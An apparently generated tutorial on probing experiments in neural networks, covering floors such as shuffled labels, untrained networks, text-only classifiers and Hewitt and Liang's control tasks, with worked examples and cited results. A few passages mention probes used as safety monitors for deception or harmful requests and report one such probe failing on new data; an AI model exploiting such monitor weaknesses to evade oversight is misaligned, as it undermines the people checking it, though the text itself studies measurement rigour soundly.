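# Controls, floors and margins in probing experiments

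## What a probe score means and why it needs a floor

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Training the probe does not change the network. For example, after a language model processes the sentence "Lyon is the capital of France", a probe could use the model's internal numbers to predict whether the sentence is true. If most of the probe's predictions on new sentences are right, the researcher has some reason to think that those numbers carry information about truth.

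*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words. Researchers working on image models had the same idea at about the same time. Safety researchers have since adopted probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) lists probes that predict whether a statement is true, whether a response is deceptive and whether a model will refuse a request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares probe designs for use in production.

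Probing experiments rely on scores, but a score alone shows little. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what the same procedure would have scored if the researcher's explanation were wrong. That comparison score is the floor, and the margin is how far the probe's score exceeds it.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. These vectors are called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

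To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer, runs a set of example texts through the network and stores one vector per text. This vector can be computed in different ways. Tsatsos averages the activations of the last eight tokens, while *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026), which looks for emotions in a smaller Llama model, averages over the whole text. The researcher then labels each vector, for example as "true" or "false", and splits the labelled examples into a training set and a held-out test set.

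Most probes are linear. They have one weight for each number in the vector, and their output is the weighted sum plus an offset, written w · x + b. For a yes/no property, an output above zero means yes. Fitting the probe means searching for the weights and offset that give the smallest prediction error on the training set. Some researchers instead use a small neural network, which can capture patterns that no weighted sum can express but can also memorise more of the training set.

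Only the score on held-out examples counts. With 4,096 weights and 800 training examples, a linear probe can generally fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the probe will do well on new examples.

Even a good held-out score supports only a limited claim. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take high probe accuracy to mean that the property can be decoded from the activations. A probe alone cannot show whether later layers of the network use that property.

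### Accuracy, AUROC and R²

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe answers correctly. It is easy to misread because it depends on how common each answer is. Suppose a test set has 900 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones. A rule that always answers "harmless" has an accuracy of 0.90 but catches no harmful messages. Researchers call this score the majority-class accuracy. A probe that scores 0.91 on the same set has a margin of only 0.01 over it. On a set with 500 messages of each kind, the majority-class accuracy is 0.50, so a probe that scores 0.91 has a margin of 0.41.

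The score from random guessing, or chance, can be lower than the majority figure. On the 90/10 set, a coin flip scores 0.50, and a rule that guesses "harmful" at random one time in ten scores 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The majority figure is therefore the one to beat when the classes are unequal. The two figures are the same when the classes are equal in size. For example, Bollepally and colleagues used ten emotions with 400 texts each, so both figures are 10%.

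AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the problem of class balance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as one half. The 90/10 set has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so if there are no ties, an AUROC of 0.80 means the harmful message has the higher score in 72,000 of them. Chance is 0.5 whatever the split, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The rule that always answers "harmless" gives every message the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5.

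Some properties are quantities, such as the latitude of a city. For these the usual score is R², the share of the variance in the target that the probe's predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. Always predicting ȳ gives an R² of 0, so 0 is the counterpart of majority-class accuracy. Held-out R² can fall below 0 when the predictions are worse than ȳ.

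### Why chance is often too low a floor

Beating chance and majority-class accuracy rules out the explanation that a probe is using only the frequency of the labels. Most serious alternative explanations can also account for scores above these baselines. A probe's score depends on the probe, the network and the data, and any of these can raise it without the network having computed anything of interest.

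Most often, the words of the input already reveal the label. In the study by Bollepally and colleagues, people had written short descriptions of situations that matched an emotion, and the probe had to recover the emotion from the activations. It was right 63.6% of the time, 53.6 points above chance. The same study also trained a classifier on word counts alone, giving rare words more weight, with no access to the network. It reached 54.6%, which reduces the probe's margin to 9 points. The classifier did this well because some descriptions contain words close in meaning to their labels. For example, one labelled "afraid" begins "I was scared", and one labelled "grateful" contains "thankful". A 9-point margin may still be worth reporting, but it is a much smaller finding than the comparison with chance suggests.

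Sometimes a better floor removes the finding altogether. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reexamined a network trained on move sequences from Othello, a board game whose central rule is that players flip their opponent's discs by enclosing them. An earlier study had fitted a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty, and its accuracy was 0.74, against 0.46 for chance. Garg then built a predictor from the record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips, and it scored 0.80, higher than the probe. The problem was with the labels rather than the network. When a later study labelled the squares relative to the player to move, as "mine", "theirs" or empty, a linear probe reached 0.99, against a floor of 0.81.

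Text cues matter in practice to anyone who wants to use a probe as a monitor. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for harmful requests on data sets that were not used in training. One probe, fitted to a small Gemma model from Google, scored 99.6% on familiar data but 29.5% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The drop alone does not show why the probe failed, so the study also compared the probes with simple classifiers based on short word sequences. Tsatsos made this comparison on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words also occur in harmless requests ("How can I kill a Python process?"). His probes beat the best text classifier there by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On another prompt set the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, so the margin depends on the data set as well as the probe.

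A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. Held-out testing guards against this, but not when the same items appear in both the training and test sets, as words often do. If a researcher probes for parts of speech, the word "table" may occur in dozens of training sentences and dozens of test sentences, and a probe that can recognise the word can look up its usual label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's 2019 post on his work with Percy Liang, draws an analogy with a camera. One can train a classifier to recognise objects in the camera's pictures, but nobody would conclude that the camera had learned to recognise objects. Hewitt and Liang measured memorisation by giving each word a random label and scoring the probe on that task as well.

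A probe can also score well on a network that hasn't learned anything. Even with random weights, a network turns different inputs into different vectors, and those vectors keep much of the information in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotion in a dead fish, describes a probe for positive or negative sentiment. The probe was fitted to the activations of BERT, an older language model, with random weights, on 300 sentences from film reviews, and its accuracy was well above trivial. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) compared six models of electrical brain recordings with untrained copies of themselves. For half of the models, the untrained copy did at least as well as the trained one on sleep staging and emotion recognition. The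 proportion may differ for language models, but the comparison takes little effort to repeat.

The last of these rival explanations is the researcher's own procedure. Probing each of a network's dozens of layers gives dozens of scores, and the highest is partly luck. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, estimated the size of this effect. The study scored 45 pairs of true and false sentences along a single direction in activation space and took the best of 29 layers. It then swapped "true" and "false" at random within the pairs and repeated the whole procedure, including the search over layers, 200 times. With these random labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in one repetition in twenty. The real result was 0.938, well above both. A result of 0.65 would have looked respectable against 0.5, but it would have been unremarkable compared with the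 scores from random labels.

Choosing the layer without using the test set avoids this luck. Bollepally and colleagues choose it from training data alone, as does Tsatsos. Jeon and colleagues found that choosing the layer by its test score raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

Each of these rival explanations needs its own control condition, a rerun of the procedure with one ingredient removed or randomised so that only that explanation can produce the score. A control that rules out one explanation may not rule out another. For example, shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the activations and the words of the text, so the shuffled score will be near chance even when the words give the answer away. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses two controls, which it treats as complementary. It uses shuffled labels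 to check the association between labels and activations, and a text classifier to check what the surface wording supplies.

### The procedure in outline

A probing experiment with a proper floor has five steps.

1. State the claim in a form that a result could contradict. "The network represents parts of speech" is too loose. Hewitt's version is narrower: the activations predict the property, for a stated family of probes trained in a stated way on a stated data set, on held-out examples, and better than a baseline.
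2. Name the rival explanation that would produce a high score if the claim were false.
3. Run the control condition for that rival, and keep everything else the same, from the division of the data to the search over layers.
4. Set the required margin, the amount by which the probe must exceed the floor before anyone accepts the claim. Garg advises researchers to fix the terms of the comparison before they look at the probe's score, and the same caution applies to the margin.
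5. Report the probe's score and the floor together.

Probing studies vary in how carefully they use controls. Jeon and colleagues found that most reports on models of brain recordings lacked an untrained copy of the model, a baseline of simple signal features and a layer chosen without the test data. *Represented but misread* (2026), a more careful study, probes language models for information about authorship. It repeats its procedure with shuffled labels and adds four baselines, three built from the text and one from the model's input embeddings before the first layer. Barez and colleagues put control baselines first in their list of six standards for probing studies.

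### An invented example

In this invented example, a researcher has 1,000 statements, half of which have a certain yes/no property. She uses 800 for training and 200 for testing, and both sets are balanced. The network has 32 layers, and its activations have 4,096 dimensions. She fits a linear probe at every layer, and the best one classifies 142 of the 200 test statements correctly, an accuracy of 0.71.

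Training and test sets of this size are common. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, also trained on 800 statements and tested on 200, using a correct and an incorrect version of each of 500 medical facts.

The hypothetical researcher then runs three controls. She refits the probe with shuffled labels, fits the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights, and trains a classifier on only the text of the statements.

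| Condition | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe, best of 32 layers | 0.71 |
| Text alone | 0.64 |
| Untrained network | 0.60 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.50 |
| Chance and majority class | 0.50 |

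## Shuffled labels: what they test and how to shuffle

In the invented example, the probe reached an accuracy of 0.71, and the same procedure with shuffled labels reached 0.50. Shuffling is usually the easiest control to run because it needs no second network or new data. It also predates the probing of language models. Golland and Fischl demonstrated it in 2003 on classifiers that separate two groups of medical scans, using few scans with many measurements each. Probing experiments also often have more numbers per example than they have examples.

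### The null hypothesis

A null hypothesis is a claim that a test tries to reject. Here the claim is that the labels are independent of the activations. Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017), in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, state it in the same form for classifiers in general. In symbols, with x for the activations and y for the label:

P(y | x) = P(y)

If this holds, knowing a statement's activations does not change the probability of its label. On new statements, no probe, however complex, can then do better than guessing from the label frequencies, except by luck.

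Permuting the labels makes the null hypothesis true by removing the link between measurements and labels. For example, statement 1 might receive the label of statement 640, and statement 640 the label of statement 12. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer's Disease*, a study of dementia diagnosis from electrical brain recordings, notes that a permutation leaves the measurements, the class sizes and the whole analysis procedure unchanged.

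Permuting something other than the labels would test a different hypothesis. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) pairs the label permutation with a test that permutes each feature's values within each class. In a probing experiment, this would keep each activation number's relation to the label but break the relations among the 4,096 numbers. It tests whether the probe relies on combinations of numbers, so a probe could fail it and still have found a real association between the activations and the label.

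### The procedure

For the invented example, the control has four steps.

1. Permute the labels among the statements. Leave the activations and the division into training and test sets as they were.
2. Repeat every step of the real run that used labels. This includes tuning the probe's settings, fitting it at all 32 layers and choosing a layer.
3. Score the chosen probe on the held-out statements.
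4. Start again with a new permutation, many times over. The scores form the null distribution, and their average is the floor.

A researcher can calculate a p-value from the share of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real score, and this use determines how many times she needs to repeat the shuffle.

Using the same data splits for the real and shuffled labels matters because some splits are easier than others. *Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing*, a study of brain activity in sleep, generated its splits once per participant and reused them for the real and shuffled runs.

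### Why the whole pipeline has to run again

If the researcher keeps the probe she fitted to the real labels and shuffles only the test labels, she can see in seconds how much chance alone can change a score on 200 test answers. This shortcut leaves out any luck from tuning the probe and comparing layers.

The danger is greatest when an early step uses the labels of the whole data set. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* describes a pipeline that ranks points in a brain network by how well they separate the diagnoses, keeps the best and then fits a classifier to them. With enough points, some will separate the diagnoses by chance. If the researchers had shuffled the labels after the ranking, only the real run would have benefited from these chance separations. They therefore shuffled the labels before any analysis and ran the complete pipeline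 from scratch 1,000 times.

If an experiment picks the best of several settings, each shuffled run should do the same. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* tried ten settings for how many features to keep. It also tried all ten in each of 10,000 permutations, recorded the highest accuracy from each permutation, and compared the real accuracies with the distribution of those highest values.

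A probing study that reports the best test score from 32 layers should also record the best of 32 scores with shuffled labels. On 200 balanced test statements, the shuffled-label score at one layer has a standard deviation of about 0.035. If the 32 layers were unrelated, the best score would average about 0.57. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real average would be lower, but still above 0.50. Vicidomini's shuffled runs show the same effect in real data.

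The floor of 0.50 in the invented table therefore depends on how the researcher picked her layer. Suppose she used cross-validation within the 800 training statements. She divided them into parts, scored each part with a probe fitted to the rest, and took the layer with the best average score. If she did this in the real run and in every shuffled run, the test statements did not affect the choice of layer, and the shuffled average stays at 0.50.

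### Training labels only, or all labels

Researchers differ on which labels to shuffle. *MVPANI*, a toolkit for analysing brain images, shuffles the training labels, fits a classifier to the training samples and scores it on the test samples. The study of cognitive decline shuffles all the labels before any other step.

With one fixed division of the data, permuting only the training labels and permuting the test labels as well both give a valid test of independence. On balanced data, the shuffled scores average about 50% under either method, but their spread can differ greatly. In an extreme case, the activations consist of a single number, +1 for every statement with the property and −1 for every statement without it. A probe fitted to the real labels scores 100%. If only the training labels are permuted, they will by chance agree with the real ones in slightly more or slightly less than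 half of the statements. A probe fitted to them scores 100% on the real test labels if they agree in more than half, and 0% if they agree in less than half, because it then points the wrong way. About half of the shuffled runs therefore match the real score, and the test misses a perfect association. If the test labels are permuted as well, every shuffled score is close to 50% and the real score stands out.

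This effect is weaker in thousands of dimensions, but it is still a good reason to permute the test labels too. Cross-validation is another reason. If a researcher reshuffles the training labels for each fold, the same statement can have different labels in different fits, which never happens in the real run. Permuting all the labels once at the start avoids this.

In the invented example, permuting all 1,000 labels together could leave the training set with 406 positive labels and the test set with 94, although both sets were balanced before the shuffle. Permuting the 800 training labels and the 200 test labels separately prevents this.

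### Why training scores are useless here

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows why the control needs held-out statements. It counts the ways of labelling N points with two labels so that a flat boundary through the origin separates them. In d dimensions the number is

C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

The points must be in general position, meaning that any d of them (or all of them, if there are fewer than d) are linearly independent. A linear probe can then perfectly fit C(N, d) of the 2^N possible labellings, a share of C(N, d)/2^N.

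For example, four points on a plane have two coordinates each. A linear probe also has an offset, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. The offset acts as a third coordinate that equals 1 for every point, so d = 3. By the formula, the probe can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings are those in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

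When N is no larger than d, the sum includes every possible value of k, so it equals 2^(N − 1) and C(N, d) = 2^N, the total number of labellings. The invented researcher has N = 800 and d = 4,096, so a linear probe can separate her training statements under all 2^800 labellings. Its training accuracy is 100% on both the shuffled and the real labels.

A heavy penalty on large weights can keep the probe from reaching 100% training accuracy on shuffled labels, and the probe cannot classify two statements correctly if they have identical activations but different labels. Adding training data also makes a perfect fit less likely, but slowly. The share of labellings that a probe can fit perfectly falls to one half at N = 2d, which for this network means more than 8,000 training statements. Even beyond that point, the probe fits some of the random labels, so its training accuracy on them stays above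 chance.

None of this fitting carries over to held-out statements whose labels are independent of the activations. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, point out that comparing held-out accuracy with chance indirectly tests whether two groups come from the same distribution. If the groups do, the held-out error centres on one half. The paper analyses a simple linear classifier on two bell-shaped distributions that differ only in their averages. As the amount of data grows, a test based on the classifier's accuracy detects a difference about as well as the best possible test, though it may be worse by a constant factor.

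When a probe does not beat its shuffled floor, the labels may be independent of the activations, or 800 statements may be too few to find a weak association. The size of a score is a poor guide to whether it would pass a permutation test. Arias and colleagues ran eight classification methods on 65 two-class data sets and measured each run by its F-score, which combines false alarms and misses in one number. Of the 950 runs with an F-score from 0.5 up to 0.9, 459 clearly passed the test and 471 clearly failed it.

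### Exchangeability and groups

Permuting labels individually assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every reordering is as probable as the order in the data. This assumption is reasonable for 1,000 unrelated statements, but it fails when rows share a document, a speaker or a position in a sequence.

Suppose a researcher has 100 documents of ten sentences each, and every sentence takes its document's label. She splits the sentences at random, so most documents appear in both the training and test sets. A probe can then score well by identifying a sentence's document from its vocabulary and assigning that document's training label, even if the documents' labels were random. If she shuffles labels across individual sentences, those from the same document get different labels, and identifying the document no longer helps. The floor is therefore 0.50, and the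 probe's margin over it looks like evidence about the property, even though it could come from identifying documents.

She should shuffle the labels between whole documents, so that the ten sentences in each document still share one label. The control probe can then gain as much from recognising documents as the real probe does, which raises the floor. Hewitt and Liang apply the same idea to words, giving every occurrence of a word the same random label.

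She can also keep each document entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses a stricter split, holding out one whole type of constructed scenario at a time. Even with a split like these, she should still shuffle labels by document. Her 1,000 sentences have only 100 separate labels, so shuffling sentence by sentence would make the null distribution too narrow.

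Other questions call for shuffling labels within groups. Suppose two speakers contribute equally many statements, and 80% of the first speaker's statements are true but only 20% of the second's. A probe that recognises only the speaker has an accuracy of 0.80. Permuting all the labels together gives a floor of 0.50 and a margin of 0.30. Permuting them within each speaker preserves each speaker's rate of truth, so the control can also reach 0.80 and the margin disappears.

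Both results are correct. Shuffling across speakers tests whether the activations predict truth by any route, including the speaker's identity, while shuffling within each speaker tests whether they predict truth among statements by the same speaker. Shuffling within groups doesn't work when all the rows in each group have the same label, as in the document example, because every permutation reproduces the original data.

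In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) had to account for position. Jiang trained small networks to track a changing state as they read a sequence, and probed them for that state at every step. The state was whether the number of ones so far was odd or even in one task, the depth of nested brackets (0 to 10) in another, and the current arrangement of three objects (six possibilities) in a third.

Position alone partly predicts the label. Depth rises or falls by one at each bracket, so it is always odd after an odd number of brackets. After the first move, only two of the six arrangements are possible. Jiang therefore shuffled whole trajectories, giving each sequence all the labels from another sequence in their original order, so a label from step 12 stayed at step 12. The control used ten permutations across three training runs.

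| Task | Equal guessing among all states | Floor from position | Range of average shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 0.500 | 0.5000 | 0.4980–0.5020 |
| Bracket depth | 0.091 | 0.2423 | 0.2415–0.2432 |
| Three objects | 0.167 | 0.1771 | 0.1747–0.1788 |

The shuffled probes scored only what position predicts at every layer. The real probes scored 1.000 on bracket depth, at least 0.9997 on odd or even, and at least 0.938 on the three objects. These margins are so large that the choice of floor does not change the conclusion. The choice would matter for a probe that scored 0.25 on bracket depth, because that score is almost three times what equal guessing gives but barely above what position gives.

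A group can also be a set of prompts about the same question. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) studied language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. They probed 16 models for whether the documents in a prompt answer the question, lack the answer or contradict each other. They built one prompt of each kind for each of 2,391 questions and kept the three prompts for a question on the same side of the split. The probes' accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. For 13 of the models, they also report a control with shuffled labels. Its accuracy averaged 0.332, against 0.333 for chance on three equal classes, and no model's average was above 0.341.

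Huq and colleagues say only that they trained the probe on shuffled labels, not whether they also permuted the test labels or chose the layer again for each shuffle. They chose the layer on separate validation questions, so repeating that choice would hardly have changed the average. Permuting the three labels within each question would have matched the design more closely, because shuffling across questions can give one question three "conflict" labels. This is a small concern because the margins are 0.36 or more.

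### Scores below chance

Shuffled scores sometimes average below chance, and real scores can fall below it too, even though a probe that has found nothing should score about 0.50. This usually happens because the training and test sets were drawn from one small, balanced set, so whatever is over-represented in training is under-represented in the test.

A random split of 40 examples, 20 from each class, might put 17 positives and 15 negatives in a training set of 32. The eight test examples then include only three positives, so a rule that always predicts the more common training label gets three of the eight right. Averaged over all 32/8 splits, the rule's accuracy is about 0.38. With 1,000 balanced examples, 800 of them for training, the average is about 0.475. The extreme case is leaving out one example at a time. The rule is then wrong every time, because the example left out always belongs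 to the class that is now rarer in training.

The same thing happens within topics and pairs. Suppose a data set has 500 facts, each in a true and a false version, and the researcher splits the 1,000 sentences at random into training and test sets. "The heart has four chambers" is in the training set, labelled "true", and "The heart has three chambers" is in the test set. The two sentences have nearly the same activations, so a probe that has memorised the first will label the second "true" as well.

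An ordinary shuffle hides this problem because it gives the two versions of a fact the same label about half the time. The shuffled average then returns to roughly 0.50, while the real score is still too low. Swapping labels only within pairs, as Vicidomini did, keeps the two labels opposite and reproduces the error. The better remedy is to keep both versions on the same side of the split and balance the classes on each side.

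A floor below chance also inflates the margin. If a probe scores 0.52 and its shuffled control averages 0.45, most of the reported 0.07 margin comes from the way the data were divided. The researcher should correct the division and rerun both the probe and the control.

### What passing leaves open

A probe that clearly beats its shuffled floor shows that the labels and the activations are somehow associated. This is a low bar, because a network computes its activations from the text, so almost any label people assign by reading the text will have some association with the activations.

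The association may come from a confound, something that happens to vary with the label in this data set. If the true statements came from textbooks and a language model wrote the false ones, a probe could detect the source rather than truth. Shuffling cannot reveal this, because it breaks the label's link to the source along with every other link.

The shuffled-label control also fails to detect cues in the wording, for the same reason. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* reports near-chance scores with shuffled labels for all five models, but its probes beat a text classifier across most layers for only three of them, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models. For the two smallest models, passing the shuffled control is little evidence that the activations add any information beyond the words.

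Huq and colleagues have stronger evidence, since a classifier based on word frequencies reached only 0.356 on their task. But they made their "conflict" prompts by adding a copy of the right document with the answer changed, so a probe might be detecting two nearly identical passages, which word frequencies capture poorly. When they translated the documents of 60 prompts into another language and back, the probes still scored 0.83 and 0.80 on the two models they tested. This doesn't rule out that explanation, because two near-copies would probably still resemble each other after translation.

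A shuffled control also does not show that training put the information into the network. In the invented example, the untrained network and the text alone both scored above the shuffled floor, although neither used anything the network had learned.

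## Control tasks that measure memorisation

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the control task to show how much of a probe's score comes from memorising. Shuffling labels one example at a time cannot show this, so a control task assigns random labels to words instead.

### One random label per word

A word type is a distinct word, so "fish" is one type however often it occurs. A researcher builds a control task for part-of-speech tagging in four steps.

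1. List every word type in the training and test data.
2. Draw one label at random for each type, from the same set of labels as the real task. Hewitt and Liang draw each tag about as often as it occurs in the real data, so the label frequencies stay similar.
3. Give every occurrence of a type that type's label, in the training and test sets alike.
4. Fit the same kind of probe to the same activations and score it on the test set.

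Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a language has only three words, "they", "eat" and "fish", and the random draw labels "they" and "eat" as nouns and "fish" as a pronoun.

| Sentence | Real tags | Control labels |
|---|---|---|
| They eat fish (training) | pronoun, verb, noun | noun, noun, pronoun |
| They fish (test) | pronoun, verb | noun, pronoun |

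"Fish" changes its real tag between the two sentences but keeps its control label. A probe that memorises the control labels from the first sentence will label both words of the second correctly. Information about grammar would not help it, because the control labels have nothing to do with grammar. A probe that memorised the real tags instead would get "they" right and "fish" wrong.

Memorising only works for words that occur in training, which sets a ceiling on control accuracy. If 95% of the words in a test set also occur in training, and the most common label is right for 15% of the others, the ceiling is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.15, or about 0.96.

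A control task is thus a shuffle by group, with words as the groups, but it needs the same words in the training and test sets. If every test word were new, the probe could not use memorised labels, and its control accuracy would fall to chance.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested the method on ELMo, a 2018 language model whose recurrent layers read a sentence word by word in both directions. They used about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text labelled using a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. These are their results for ELMo's first recurrent layer, in per cent.

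| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raises real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6. The small gain on real tags may therefore come from the probe's greater capacity to memorise. The last two probes compress each activation vector to ten numbers before predicting a tag. This barely reduces accuracy on the real task but reduces it considerably on the control task, so most of the larger probes' capacity was unnecessary for tagging.

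Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the usual way to limit a probe's complexity at the time, but it did not help here. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the 1,000-unit probe had a selectivity of 4.1. Training on fewer sentences did help with tagging, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a list of words.

Hewitt and Liang also probed for dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In "They eat fish", both "they" and "fish" depend on "eat". The probe predicts the position of the word depended on, and because sentences differ in length, a fixed random position would not work as a control label. Instead, the control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

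| Probe, default settings | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, and it scores each pair with one weight matrix. Hewitt and Liang give its selectivity as 16.7 in their text, but in their results table they assign that figure to a probe with dropout. The negative value in the second row means that the probe learned the random rules slightly better than the syntax. Three rules may simply be easier to learn than English grammar, so this value does not show that ELMo's activations lack syntax.

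### The floor moves with the activations

Accuracy on a control task depends on both the probe and the activations, because the probe can only recall a word's label if it can recognise the word from the activations. Hewitt and Liang fitted the same linear probe to three sets of activations, two from ELMo's recurrent layers and one from an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. They report accuracy and selectivity, and subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control accuracy.

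| Activations | Real task | Selectivity | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 75.7 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 71.2 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 65.2 |

Layer 1 looks better than layer 2 on accuracy alone, and layer 2 scores only 0.3 points above the untrained network. But Hewitt and Liang suggest that, because a linear probe can recognise words less easily in layer 2, it must rely on something else that ELMo computed to tag them almost as well as from layer 1.

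This is plausible, but selectivity alone does not show which layer represents parts of speech better. It rises by 5.4 points from layer 1 to layer 2 only because control accuracy falls by 6 points, while real accuracy falls by 0.6. One layer can be more selective than another just because it retains less information about which word it is processing, so researchers comparing layers should report both accuracies and the difference.

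### Row-level shuffles under the same name

Some researchers use the term "control task" for an ordinary label shuffle. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed six models for geographical knowledge. One of their probes takes the activations for two country names and predicts whether the countries share a border. For the control, they randomly permuted the targets, refitted the probe and averaged ten repetitions. The control accuracies are between 0.49 and 0.52, as expected on a balanced yes/no task. Accuracies on the real labels range from 0.81 to 0.87, and the reported selectivities from 0.30 to 0.37.

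Selectivity in this sense is only accuracy minus chance, so it cannot reveal memorisation, which the border task allows. The same country can appear in many pairs, and a probe that has learned from the training pairs that Iceland has no land borders can correctly label any test pair that includes Iceland. A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would put each country in one of two random groups and label a pair "yes" if both countries belong to the same group. A probe that memorised each country's group would then do better on the control, which would raise the floor.

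The looser usage persists. Barez and colleagues define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which fits both procedures.

The choice between them can change a result considerably. Suppose the 1,000 statements in the invented example are about 100 cities, with ten statements for each, and every city occurs in both the training and test sets. The researcher gives each city one random label, and the probe scores 0.58 on these labels, so its selectivity is 0.71 − 0.58 = 0.13. If she instead shuffles labels across single statements, the probe scores 0.50, and she could also report 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21 as selectivity. She should therefore state whether she assigned the random labels by statement, city or word.

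### Is a random labelling a fair comparison?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs controls but object to how Hewitt and Liang build theirs. A control task always gives "love" the same label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb, so the task contains no ambiguity and hardly resembles language. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a "probe" with no learned weights solves it as well as anything can. It looks up each test word in the training set and returns the label it finds there, or the most common label if the word is new.

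One can reply that this makes the task a clean measure of memorisation, since a high score can hardly come from anything else. But the objection counts against a common reading of selectivity, which takes control accuracy to be the score the probe would get on the real task from word identity alone. A probe has to learn random labels one word at a time, whereas it can extend the patterns in real tags from one word to similar ones.

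A probe's selectivity does not measure how much context contributes to its accuracy. The linear probe on ELMo's layer 1 tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and its control accuracy was 71.2%, so its selectivity was 26.0. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) fitted a probe with two hidden layers to layer 0, where each vector depends on a single word and not on its context. That probe tagged 93.7% of words correctly, so word identity accounts for most of the linear probe's accuracy.

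Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring the contribution of context directly. They fit one probe to the activations and another to a fixed vector for each word type, then compare how much uncertainty about the part-of-speech tag remains. English tags carry 3.61 bits of uncertainty on average, of which 0.23 remain with BERT activations and 0.39 with fixed fastText vectors. The gain from context is therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT beat the fixed vectors on part of speech in only five of eleven languages. It beat them in all eleven on dependency labels, such as subject and object, but by at most about 12%.

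### Should memorising count against a probe?

Pimentel and colleagues also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation at all. People have to memorise words to use a language, and a researcher who maximises selectivity will choose a probe that is bad at memorising.

The comparison with people is flawed because the probe, not the network, memorises the labels in a control task. The researcher supplies those labels, so memorising them is no evidence about what the network learned. The warning about maximising selectivity is sound, though. On dependency edges, a penalty on large weights raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2, but lowered its accuracy on the real task from 92.3 to 90.5. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may prefer the more accurate kind of probe on such a task.

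Behind this objection is a different view of what probing is for. Pimentel and colleagues take its goal to be estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

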